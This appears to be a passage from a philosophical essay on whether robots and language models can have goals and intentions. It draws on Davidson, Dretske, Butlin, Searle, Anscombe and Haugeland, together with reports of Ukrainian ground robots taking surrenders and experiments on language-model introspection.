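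Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine has no intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. He compares the machine to a suitor who recites love poetry that another man whispers to him. The lines are good, but the suitor is only passing them on. This seems right about the suitor, though it helps Block as much as his opponents. Someone who only heard the lines couldn't tell that another man had supplied them, so the "behaviour" has to include where the words came from.

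### Machines that learn and search ahead

Reinforcement learning, the training by reward that produced the habit-trained robot, is a harder case because nobody writes an intention into the program. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems trained this way meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. He stresses, as he had in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, that they learn to value steps that bring reward only through what they lead to.

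The simplest habit-trained robot does not do this, since it counts only the reward that follows at once. A common fuller rule is:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best next value − old value)

Here the best next value is the highest value the robot has stored for any action in the situation it reaches, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose walking round a table brings no reward but takes the robot to a spot where its best action has a value of 1. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, one update raises the value of walking round the table from 0 to 0.09. After many repetitions the value approaches 0.9, and the robot takes the detour even though no reward has ever directly followed it and the robot makes no prediction about where it leads.

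Butlin makes a stronger claim about systems that do predict. Such a system has a model of its surroundings that gives the probability of each next state for every action in every state, and it searches forward through the model for actions that lead to states it values. Butlin thinks it is reasonable to say that this system acts for reasons, because it represents facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals, and acts on those facts. The planning robot fits this description. If it values an end to the threat, the chance that the man will pick up his gun again counts in favour of firing, and that chance is part of what made the robot fire. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a still stricter condition, that an agent of any kind must be able to model what would happen if it acted differently.

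Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), thinks that Butlin has described goal-directed control, which is less than acting for reasons. Dung wants the reasons to be the system's own. He proposes that they are if the system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or reject them. Beliefs, in his sense, are states that carry information about objects and their properties, combine with one another and with different goals, and change with new evidence. He thinks that some systems that plan with a model might already have such beliefs, or soon will, but reflection is much harder to achieve.

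Butlin and Dung may be describing different things. Butterfill, in *Two kinds of purposive action*, separates actions that happen because they are reasonable from actions that happen partly because the agent finds them reasonable. People who run when they see the last bus about to leave may hope to reach it in time, or hope that the driver will see them and wait. They often could not say which, although there may be a fact about which consideration set them running. Butterfill reserves "done for reasons" for cases where the agent is aware of the reasons, but he still counts the run as purposive, along with much of what infants, dogs and rats do. The planning robot's shot is purposive in the same way as the run.

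Dung avoids choosing a single threshold by treating agency as five separate dimensions, so one machine can score higher than another on some and lower on others.

| Dung's dimension | What raises the score | How the four robots score |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking some state in many situations; at the high end, calculating which action has the best expected result | Rule-following: barely above zero. Habit-trained: low. Planning: high |
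| Autonomy | Acting without a prompt; relying on learning more than on what designers put in | Habit-trained: high. Planning: high if it learned its model |
| Efficacy | Changing the physical world without human help | High for all but the scripted robot |
| Planning | Having learned that a step is useful for later ones; looking further ahead | Habit-trained: low, and only with the fuller rule. Planning: higher if it learned its model |
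| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons | None of the four reflects on its reasons |

The scripted robot scores zero throughout, even though its gun works, because Dung holds that an agent must have at least a minimal goal. For that minimal level, he accepts Dennett's test of whether attributing goals to a thing helps predict its behavior. He requires facts about its internal workings, or experiments that reveal them, only for the higher levels.

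A newer scheme, from Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), sorts agency by type rather than amount. It classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A company, for example, has collective, legal, non-human agency, since it can sign contracts and be sued in its own name. A robot acting alone would be an individual non-human agent, and Fourie considers both the legal and moral versions of that controversial. He places intention under moral agency, and doubts that any AI system meets the standard for it. Under his scheme, a court could one day treat ED-209 as a legal agent without deciding whether it meant to kill anybody.

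### What the four robots intended

The line "fire at 20" in the **scripted robot**'s program is an inner state that represents firing, in a thin sense, and causes it. But Davidson requires a belief and a pro attitude, and this robot has no representation of the room and no preference for any result. So on his account, the robot shot the man and spared the other, but did neither intentionally.

The **rule-following robot** comes a little closer to having an intention. Its sensor reading that somebody is in the target zone functions partly like a belief and helps to cause the shot. But its rule doesn't function like a desire, because it specifies a movement without any result the movement is meant to achieve. The robot could not give up firing for a better way of ending the threat, because it has no representation of the threat ending. So it had no intention in either scene.

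People who share this view disagree about the **habit-trained robot**. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that such robots can have intent. They compare the robots to people acting quickly and from habit, as people do most of the time. We don't usually say that an experienced driver changes gear unintentionally, and Davidson himself denied that every intentional action follows a piece of reasoning. But Ashton and Franklin also cite Antony Duff's legal definition, on which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if he wants it, believes that the act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The robot doesn't meet this definition, because a number makes it fire and it has no belief about what firing will do. A condition set by the philosopher Markus Schlosser, on whom Ashton and Franklin rely,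 also weakens the comparison with human habits. He allows that a habitual act can be intentional without a conscious intention at the time, but only if the agent consciously formed a relevant one in the past. The driver once changed gear on purpose, to get up a hill, but the robot never did anything similar, so on the stricter and more plausible reading it had no intention to shoot the man or to spare him.

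The **planning robot** shot intentionally. Its prediction that firing would end the threat worked as a belief, and the value of +5 worked as a pro attitude. Together they produced the shot through the calculation that compared the options, not through a fault like the jammed arm. When the robot lowered its arm in the other scene, the high value it gave that man's survival caused the movement in the same way, so it spared him intentionally too. The inner-state view also lets us say whether the robot wanted to kill or to win, which interpretationism may have to leave open. The robot's calculation gave no value to the man's death. If the bullet had only knocked him out, the robot would have achieved its goal and had no reason to fire again. Like the second of Bratman's pilots, it did not intend the death, though it may well have expected it.

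The planning robot may not have been committed to shooting him. If it recalculated everything at every moment, none of its decisions settled what it would do later, so with five seconds left on the countdown it did not yet intend to fire at zero, whatever it had just told him. To intend that, it would have needed a stored plan that it did not readily reconsider. Even a simple belief-desire-intention program has such a plan, and in that respect it comes closer to human intention.

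## The view that a machine's goals depend on how it got them

The planning robot fired because of the value its designers had given to ending the threat. One could therefore say that ending the threat was the designers' goal, and only a derived goal of the robot's. People who hold the third view think that whose goal it is depends on how it got into the machine. Some conclude that a machine's goals are always those of its makers or users. Others think that the right kind of history, such as learning, can make a goal the machine's own.

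### Surrendering to a remote-controlled robot

A machine's goals are easiest to credit to someone else when that person is steering it. Since 2025, Russian soldiers in Ukraine have reportedly surrendered to armed ground robots, and someone watching the footage could easily say that the robot spared them.

The most widely reported case took place in the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian assault brigade captures Russian troops using only drones and robots* (2025), relying on a statement from the brigade, reports that exploding drones and ground robots hit Russian bunkers and that the surviving soldiers gave up when another robot approached. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* adds that the soldiers wrote on cardboard that they wanted to surrender, and that Ukrainian forces read the message through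 a drone. Drones then guided two men to the Ukrainian lines. The CNN reporters Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko write in *‘Robots don’t bleed’* that a pilot controlled the machines from miles away. None of these accounts names the person who decided to hold back, but the restraint was human, because people read the message and controlled the weapons.

Most of this information comes from the brigade. The unit's commander told CNN that the position fell "without a single shot being fired", which is hard to reconcile with the brigade's earlier account that drones and explosive robots struck first. Kottasová and colleagues also found it hard to corroborate his claim that this was the first capture of its kind in history. In April 2026 President Zelensky also announced a first capture of this kind. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026) took him to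 mean the 2025 case, while 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* called it unclear which mission he meant, so he may not have been describing a separate event.

In January 2026 the manufacturer DevDroid released a video in which three soldiers walk towards its machine-gun robot with their hands up and lie down. *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers* (Kohlmaier, 2026) notes that nobody can independently verify the video, and that the robot has a human operator as well as software that helps to find targets. The company's head of research suspected that Ukrainian soldiers were nearby, according to Antena 3's *„Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre”*. In 24 Канал's *Кричали так, что было слышно далеко* (2026), a platoon commander describes another capture that winter, of four or five men, with a reconnaissance group close by. Kyiv has made the largest claim,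 that an operation involving robots led to the capture of more than 250 Russians. Kottasová and Vlasova could not verify this in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (2026). They report that operators in command centres controlled the robots, and the video of this operation shows human guards, so these men did not surrender to robots alone.

RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) reports that ground robots are still mostly operated remotely, by radio or fibre-optic cable. Any autonomy they have tends to cover specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions. This makes them much like Davidson's artificial man with the radio receiver. If the link failed, such a robot might still highlight a man on a screen, but it could not decide to spare him.

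Boxing robots are a mixed case. In May 2025 the state broadcaster China Media Group staged a kickboxing tournament in Hangzhou between humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. Human operators chose the punches and kicks, so if a robot stood back from a fallen opponent, its operator had made that decision. The robots' own software kept them balanced, since nobody with a handheld controller could adjust a robot's hips and ankles fast enough to keep it standing after a kick. Engineers commonly train such software by reward in a simulator. So if a boxing robot has any goal of its own, it is more likely to be staying upright than winning.

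### When the maker has gone home

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, traces the goals of a machine like the planning robot to people, even though its designers did not steer it and had never heard of the man it shot. He relies on Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, but a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use beds. Fourie argues that the ends of AI systems, such as serving users or maximising a reward, likewise come from outside, through design, training and deployment.

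Fourie thinks such a system also pursues goals that people did not choose. Once people impose a long-term goal on it, it needs whatever makes that goal achievable. A robot that has to end threats for months needs power and must avoid damage, so it may guard its battery even though nobody told it to. Fourie treats these intermediate goals as consequences of the imposed one, but no person had them in mind, so a machine's goals can't be only what its makers wanted.

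Fourie counts training as another way of imposing a purpose on a machine. Other philosophers think that learning can give a thing its own purposes, as evolution did for living things.

### Selected functions

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), the American philosopher Ruth Millikan worked out how something can have a purpose without a designer. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump, because earlier hearts that pumped kept animals alive to have offspring with hearts. Pumping, unlike the noise, therefore helps explain why there are hearts today. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has this function, which is why we can say that it malfunctions.

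Millikan explained the meaning of signals in a similar way. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. The slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because diving has helped beavers survive only when there was danger.

A thing can persist because of its effects without having a function. Butlin mentions Christopher Boorse's example of a gas hose leak that lasts because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in counting natural selection and learning from feedback as processes that do create functions. Both preserve features that have had the right effects and can build complex systems that reliably produce those effects.

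### Dretske on learning

A heart has a function but does not act. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, tried to say what else is needed for action. He held that a creature acts when thought governs its behaviour, and that this requires learning.

Butlin illustrates the account with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at various things, finds the red pellets tasty and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. It learns this partly because the state indicates red pellets; if the state had occurred at random, pecking during it would have got the bird red pellets no more often than pecking at any other time. The state now controls the pecking because of what it indicates, so Dretske calls the state a belief that a red pellet is there and the pecking an action.

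A thermostat also has an internal state that goes with low temperatures and switches on the heating. But an engineer who knew what the state indicates connected it to the heating, and the thermostat learned nothing. Dennett objected that Dretske had not explained why the connection must come from learning rather than from design or evolution. Butlin grants that a full defence would need more, but suggests that an agent must have some independence from the information that went into making it.

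The habit-trained robot seems to meet Dretske's conditions. Suppose that in its mock arrests its camera put it into a state, R, whenever the countdown reached zero with a suspect still in the target zone, and that all those suspects were armed. The robot tried various actions in R, and its trainers rewarded it for firing. With a learning rate (α) of 0.1, a starting value of 0 and a reward of 1 each time, the stored value of firing rose to 0.1 after one shot, 0.19 after two and about 0.88 after 20. If R had often occurred with nobody there, firing in that state would have brought less reward, and another action might have ended up with the highest value. So R came to control firing because it indicated an armed suspect, and on Dretske's account the robot fired because it believed it was facing one.

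This would settle whether the robot shot the man by mistake, which interpretationism left open. He had dropped his gun, so the robot's belief was false and the shooting was a mistake. But every person in training was armed, so R matched the presence of any person in the target zone as well as it matched the presence of an armed one. If R means only that a person is there, the robot made no mistake.

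We can find out what matters in the bird's case by asking which things would have tasted good, but in the robot's case we would have to ask whether its trainers would have rewarded a shot at an unarmed man. They never staged the arrest of an unarmed man, so the answer depends on what they intended, or on a line in their scoring program that never ran. The robot's beliefs would then depend on its makers, although the appeal to learning was supposed to make those beliefs independent of them.

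Dretske himself would not have accepted the robot as an example. In 1993 he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because nothing can be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had mentioned learning in neural networks five years earlier.

### Butlin on playing games and labelling pictures

Butlin agrees that agency requires a history of learning but thinks that Dretske's conditions are too broad. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It learned by *supervised learning*, in which the program gives an answer, receives the correct one and adjusts itself to make the correct answer more likely next time. AlexNet developed a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas, and learned to answer "panda" because of that correlation. It therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but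 Butlin thinks it pursues no goal and only has the function of labelling pictures, as a heart has the function of pumping blood.

Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a 2015 program that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. DQN received the score after each move but was never told which move would have been correct. Unlike AlexNet's answers, DQN's moves also affected which image came next. Like the robot that learned to walk round a table, DQN had to learn to choose moves for what they lead to. For Butlin, a thing is an agent if it produces its outputs because of learning that is sensitive to how useful their consequences are. Its goal is to get more of the reward over the whole game or task.

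This view rules out some systems that look like agents. A program that works out which of several slot machines pays best learns from rewards, but its choices don't change the situation it faces next. A program that plans with a model supplied by its programmer hasn't learned anything. But a system that learned by reinforcement remains an agent even when it can no longer learn, because its past learning still explains what it does.

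Butlin also considers a program trained by supervised learning to copy DQN's every move. He denies that the copy is an agent, because how useful the moves were affected only the examples it copied, not how it learned. In practice, imitators often fail when a small error takes them into a situation their examples did not cover. But if the copy handled new situations as well as DQN, it would be hard to see why only DQN was trying to win.

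### Robots and language models with both kinds of training

Many current robots begin with supervised learning, in which they copy recordings of movements that people made while steering them. Some then practise on their own and receive rewards. On Butlin's account, copying alone gives a robot no goals, but practice can give it some if it has to learn what its movements lead to.

Large language models also have a mixed training history. They first learn to predict the next word of existing texts. Butlin says that this does not make them agents, because their predictions during training do not affect the text they see next. Writing a goal into such a model's instructions, as the makers of Smallville did for its residents, would not change this. After this first stage, developers often train the model further by reinforcement. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that learned in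 this way from people's ratings of its responses, but he does not say whether it is an agent.

Whether the model meets his conditions depends on what counts as one output. If an output is a whole response, the model resembles the slot-machine program, because it answers, receives a score and moves on to an unrelated request. If an output is a single word, each word changes the text the model continues, and the score comes only at the end, as in a long game.

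Longer tasks remove this ambiguity. Developers now also reward language models for tasks such as repairing software, in which the model runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. Its outputs change its later inputs on either way of counting, so a model with this training has a good claim to be an agent in Butlin's sense. This claim is modest, because Butlin says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or the difference between goal-directed behaviour and habit.

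### A duplicate with no history

Davidson devised the most famous thought experiment about whether history matters. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), he imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. The lightning destroys him and, by chance, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and goes home to write what look like philosophy articles. Davidson thought Swampman could not recognise the friends, because he had never met them, or mean anything by his words, because he had never learned them.

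Many philosophers have taken the case as an objection to theories like Dretske's. If Swampman raised his fist over a man, heard the man beg and lowered it, most people would say that Swampman had decided to spare him. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first, citing Millikan's argument that being human depends partly on descent, so an accidental duplicate would not be human, however closely it resembled us.

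The case is less remote for robots, because engineers routinely copy software. Suppose a factory loads the habit-trained robot's stored values into 1,000 new bodies. None of the copies has ever taken part in a mock arrest, but they do have a relevant history, because they hold those values only as a result of the rewards the values earned in the original. In the same way, a new heart has its shape because earlier hearts pumped. Now suppose a random fault fills one more robot's memory with exactly the same values. It would fire and stop in the same situations as the copies, and an engineer could find no difference between them. If only the copies had goals, knowing whether a robot had a goal would not help predict its behavior. It is more plausible that history explains how a machine came to have a goal than that history is part of having one.

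### Dennett's reply about natural selection

In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), Dennett challenges the idea that a derived goal is less real than a human one. He imagines a man who wants to survive until the 25th century in a hibernation capsule. The man protects the capsule with a robot that can find energy, avoid danger and revise its plans, because he can't foresee what it will meet. All the robot's goals come from his wish to survive. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described living things, including people, as survival machines for their genes. Natural selection gave us hunger and fear because they helped our ancestors pass on their genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's goals are not its own because of where they came from, then our goals are not our own either.

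One of his targets was John Searle, who held that machines have no understanding of their own. An opponent can reply that natural selection is not a designer, because it has no goals, so our goals, unlike the robot's, don't come from somebody else's. This difference is real, and it is a good reason to hold the maker responsible for what the robot does, but it doesn't show that the robot lacks goals. A daughter may come to love the violin because her parents wanted a violinist in the family, and she may still love it after they have changed their minds.

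The operator of a Ukrainian robot can change his mind too, and his robot will then do something else. The planning robot's designers might regret giving the man's life no value, but the robot would keep shooting people like him until somebody changed that value.

### Whose goals the four robots had

The **scripted robot** had only its programmer's goals. She decided that it would fire at 20 seconds and that its arm would pause for two seconds, and nothing in the robot's history gave either action a separate purpose.

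The **rule-following robot** responds to its sensors only because its programmer knew what they indicate and wrote its rules to match. Dretske and Butlin would both class it with the thermostat. If she built it to shoot only armed suspects, it malfunctioned when it shot the man, even though every rule ran as she wrote it.

This view supports agency most strongly in the **habit-trained robot**. By Dretske's conditions, it acted in both scenes, because it had learned to fire at the end of a countdown and to lower its arm over a fallen man. Under Butlin's stricter conditions, the robot has no goal if it learned by the simplest rule, which counts only immediate reward, because it is then like the slot-machine program. If it learned by the fuller rule, which passes credit back to earlier steps, it has the goal of earning reward over the whole arrest.

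Butlin would count the planning robot as an agent with a goal of its own if it learned from experience what its actions lead to and which results bring reward. He would not if its designers supplied its model and values, even though this robot took the dropped gun into account and the habit-trained robot did not. Two planning robots with identical programs could therefore get opposite verdicts. It makes more sense to say that both shot the man to end the threat, and that the designers who wrote in the values bear more responsibility.

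## The view that intention needs understanding, consciousness or something at stake

Two planning robots with identical programs deserve the same verdict, which could be that neither intended anything. Several philosophers think that people have something no program supplies, whatever its history. John Searle thought it was understanding. Elizabeth Anscombe, who was writing about people rather than machines, held that someone who acts intentionally knows what he is doing in a special way. John Haugeland objected that nothing matters to a computer. A machine could meet one of these conditions and fail the others, so a reply to Searle would not also answer Haugeland.

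### Searle's Chinese Room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote a program that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story did not include that detail. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understands the story. Searle (1980) replied with a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*.

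He imagined himself in a locked room with a pile of Chinese writing, which he cannot read or even tell apart from Japanese. People outside pass in more Chinese sheets, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and sending other symbols back. They call the sheets a story and some questions about it, and they call what he sends back answers, but he knows none of this. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. The argument has three premises:

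1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shapes alone.
2. A person can follow any such rules, and so give all the right answers in Chinese, without understanding any Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that this person lacks.

It follows that running a program is never enough for understanding, and Searle concluded that it is never enough for intentionality either. An intention to spare a man has to be about the man. On Searle's view, a computer's symbols are about men or guns only for the people who program and use it, much as a corkscrew's goal comes only from the people who make and use it.

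Searle accepted that machines can think, because he took people to be biological machines that do. He allowed that Martians with a different chemistry might think too. He claimed that thinking, like photosynthesis, depends on what a thing's physical parts can do. A program can run on almost any hardware, so running one does not guarantee the physical powers that thinking requires.

Critics at Berkeley rejected the third premise with the *systems reply*. They said that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the paper and the stacks of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Since the system would be only a part of him, Searle concluded that it could not understand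 Chinese either. He also thought the reply would imply that his stomach understands things, because at some level of description a stomach processes information too.

The first of these conclusions doesn't follow. Suppose a man memorises Deep Blue's program and works through it in his head, with each chess position coded as digits. He might beat a grandmaster without knowing that he was playing chess. He couldn't tell us why he had moved his rook, but the explanation would still be that the rook was under attack. A functionalist can say the same about the memorised Chinese program. The man only does the arithmetic, so if anything understands the story, it isn't him. Searle would object that playing chess well isn't the same as understanding it. He may be right, but then the man's ignorance doesn't settle the matter. A functionalist also needn't accept that stomachs understand, since nothing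 a stomach does resembles answering questions about a story.

### What a camera and a gun add

Searle heard a different objection at Yale, the *robot reply*. On this view, if the program controlled a robot with a camera, arms and legs, its symbols would be connected with things in the world, and the robot would understand them. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still only follows the rules.

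If Searle were inside the planning robot during the shooting scene, he would receive some Chinese symbols, which report the dropped gun, and look up the number 0.1. He would work out that one option scores 5 and the other 4, and hand out the symbol beside the 5. The robot would then shoot a man. Searle would be innocent, because he wouldn't know there was a man. But his innocence doesn't tell us whether the robot shot on purpose, just as we wouldn't clear a human killer on the grounds that none of his brain cells knew about the victim.

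The sensors do affect what the symbols are about. In Schank's program, the word "gun" was connected only with other symbols, so it could just as well have stood for a hamburger. In the robot, a gun in front of the camera produces the symbol, and the symbol affects whether the robot fires its own weapon. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links the robot reply with causal theories of reference, according to which a word refers to something because of connections like these. The planning robot can also mistake a telephone for a gun, then look again and correct its estimate. The rule-following robot may have the same camera, but it gains much less from it because it has no way to discover a mistake.

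Searle pointed out that anyone who makes the robot reply has already conceded that thinking is more than handling symbols. This is a problem for people who claim that a program has a mind by itself, but not for someone who claims only that the robot has one.

A fighting robot also doesn't need to understand a story to have intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that a robot might have beliefs, desires and a dog's level of consciousness without understanding language, and a dog can hold back from biting. Searle himself credited dogs with intentionality, because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of the same sort of stuff as we are. He said he would also credit a robot that behaved like us, until he learned that it ran on a program. But List's point about the voter's neurons applies here too, so a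 description of the robot's program doesn't show that it has no beliefs or desires.

### Anscombe's question "why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "why?" applies to it. Someone who asks it in this sense wants a reason for acting, not just a cause. If a woman is asked why she is tapping the table, "to annoy my brother" answers the question, and so does "no particular reason". If she says that she hadn't noticed she was tapping, or that her hand has a tremor, she rejects the question, and the tapping was not intentional.

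Anscombe also held that people know without observation what they are intentionally doing. A man opening a window doesn't watch his hands to find out what he is doing. She used a shopping list to explain how this knowledge differs from an observer's. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective has written "butter" and the man has bought margarine, the detective should correct his record. If the man's own list says "butter", he has bought the wrong thing, and changing the list won't fix that.

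ED-209 tells Kinney what it is about to do and cites a law that permits it. A recording could produce the same words, even though they sound like an answer to "why?". A builder could now give such a robot a language model to produce fluent explanations of its movements. If a separate program controlled the movements and the language model based its explanations on camera images of them, those explanations would be like the detective's record.

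A machine's explanation can be like the shopper's list only if it depends on what happened inside the machine. Researchers have been testing whether language models' reports about themselves depend on what happens inside the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed.

Some of these reports are fairly accurate. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of GPT-4o to make choices on behalf of 100 invented characters. One character, for example, chose between condominiums using randomly chosen weights for five features, such as ceiling height. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature, without showing them any of their own choices. The correlation between the weights they reported and the weights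 they actually used was about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Training the models on examples of correct reports raised it to about 0.75. Versions that had not learned the characters' preferences scored close to zero, so the trained models were not just guessing what people usually want.

An outsider could make other self-reports just as well. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts a self-report as introspection if the internal state it describes helps to cause it. One test case was temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. In a follow-up, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models' temperatures. They seemed to rely on hints in the text that any reader could use.

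In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) ran the experiment closest to Anscombe's question, using models made by his employer, Anthropic. He showed a model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and replaced its reply with a random word such as "bread". He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model usually answered that it was an accident. In other trials, while the model was processing the sentence, he added the pattern of activity its network shows when it is about to discuss bread. The model then accepted "bread" as its own word more often and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern after the word had appeared did not have this effect.

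The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier internal activity as well as the text it was given. But Lindsey had chosen the word, so the answer was false and the model's reason was made up. People also make up reasons for their choices. When the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out identical pairs of stockings, shoppers tended to pick the pair on the right and then explain their choice by its quality.

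Lindsey also told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activity, and asked whether they noticed one. The two best-performing models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to notice an injected thought.

It is unclear what the successes show. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) injected nothing but told open models in the prompt that they were obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B, which had detected real injections much as Claude did, still often reported an injection, so it may have detected only that something was odd. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models can often detect an injection without being able to name it, and instead guess common words such as "apple".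 However, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the reports through several stages inside a network, which makes it unlikely that an injection simply pushes a model towards saying yes. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes further detection experiments but acknowledges that none of its results requires a model to represent its own states as such.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three small models the easier task of identifying which of ten positions in a text they had tampered with. The models averaged between 44 and 66 per cent correct, when guessing would give 10 per cent. However, the researchers had selected the concepts that worked best, and with one set of labels a model reported tampering in about 87 per cent of trials without any. By altering a few components, they could also stop a model from reporting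 a change while other components still carried its location. A robot could likewise hold a record of why it fired and still report that it did not know.

Better detection would still not be what Anscombe had in mind, because a model that finds traces of "bread" in its own network is observing itself, like a detective who has got inside the shopper's head. Predicting its own behaviour would not be enough either. Anscombe contrasted "I am going to be sick", which is normally a prediction, with "I am going to take a walk", which normally expresses an intention. The second statement is like the shopping list, because if the speaker stays at home without changing his mind, the mistake is in what he did.

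A functionalist can reply that a program could have this kind of knowledge too. Suppose a robot stores the plan "lower the arm to spare him". The plan both moves the arm and supplies the answer when someone asks what the robot is doing, so the robot doesn't need to watch its arm to answer. If the arm jams, the robot should try again to lower it, rather than correct the plan as if it were a false record. A belief-desire-intention program with a voice could do this in a modest way. None of the experiments tested for this, because the questions were about injected patterns, settings and preferences, not plans that the model was carrying out.

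Anscombe's condition may also be too strict for people. Davidson imagined a man pressing hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He doesn't know whether the tenth copy is legible, but if it is, he is making it intentionally. Anscombe allowed that animals, such as a cat stalking a bird, have intentions they cannot express, so a robot doesn't fail the condition just because it cannot speak.

### Something to lose

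In a 1979 essay on whether computers could understand ordinary language, Haugeland complained that they "don't give a damn". He thought that following a story takes more than facts about restaurants. A reader also has to see why a character is ashamed or afraid, which he thought only someone who cares about who they themselves are can do. On this view, Schank's program failed to understand the angry customer because it had no pride, and better rules would not have helped.

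Functionalists reply that caring has effects, and a machine could have states with the same effects. A mother keeps paying attention to what she cares about, even when her plans change, and gives up other things for it. The planning robot has little of this. No lasting concern of another kind ever competes with its +5 for an ended threat. A robot with many lasting concerns that limited one another over years would come closer to caring. Haugeland's supporters could still ask whether any of it mattered to the robot. If they mean that the robot would have to feel something, they are now arguing about consciousness.

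*Defining Agency* (2009), by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, sets three conditions for agency, none of which mentions feelings. It says that an agent must make itself a distinct individual, be an active source of what passes between it and its surroundings, and regulate this activity by its own norms. A bacterium meets all three. Its chemistry keeps rebuilding the membrane that separates it from the water, and it swims towards sugar, which keeps the chemistry going. Swimming the wrong way is bad for the bacterium itself, whatever anyone else wants from it.

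A robot that recharges its own battery seems to do something similar, but a starved bacterium falls apart, whereas a robot with a flat battery stays intact and restarts when somebody plugs it in. The norm "keep the battery above 20 per cent" comes from the designer. Parthemore and Whitby (2012), in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, likewise require a moral agent to be alive, meaning that it continuously produces its own parts and boundary. They take this account of life from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, and add that such a thing would not have to be biological in the usual sense or a product of evolution. An artificial agent is therefore possible, but no present robot makes its own motors.

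Self-maintenance may well explain why living things came to have goals, but a functionalist can deny that every goal depends on it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to save his friends, and the act does nothing to keep him alive. If the Terminator shut itself down to spare Connor, it too gave up its own functioning for something else. A defender might answer that only living things can acquire ideals, but that is a claim about where ideals come from, and it faces the same difficulty as the claim that Swampman has no goals. Requiring self-maintenance also does little to distinguish intending from other things that living creatures do, because a bacterium maintains itself without intending anything.

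### Killing for the right reasons

Some philosophers argue against autonomous weapons on the ground that they lack minds. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that such a weapon could not act for the right reasons even if it always picked the right targets. They compare it with a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is never moved by moral considerations. Many people would object to sending an army of such soldiers into battle, even if they made no mistakes. On the accounts of acting for a reason that they consider, a person must either believe that a consideration counts in favour of the action or find that it stands out when he thinks about the action. They deny that a machine can do either. They do not call for an absolute ban, because a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh their objection.

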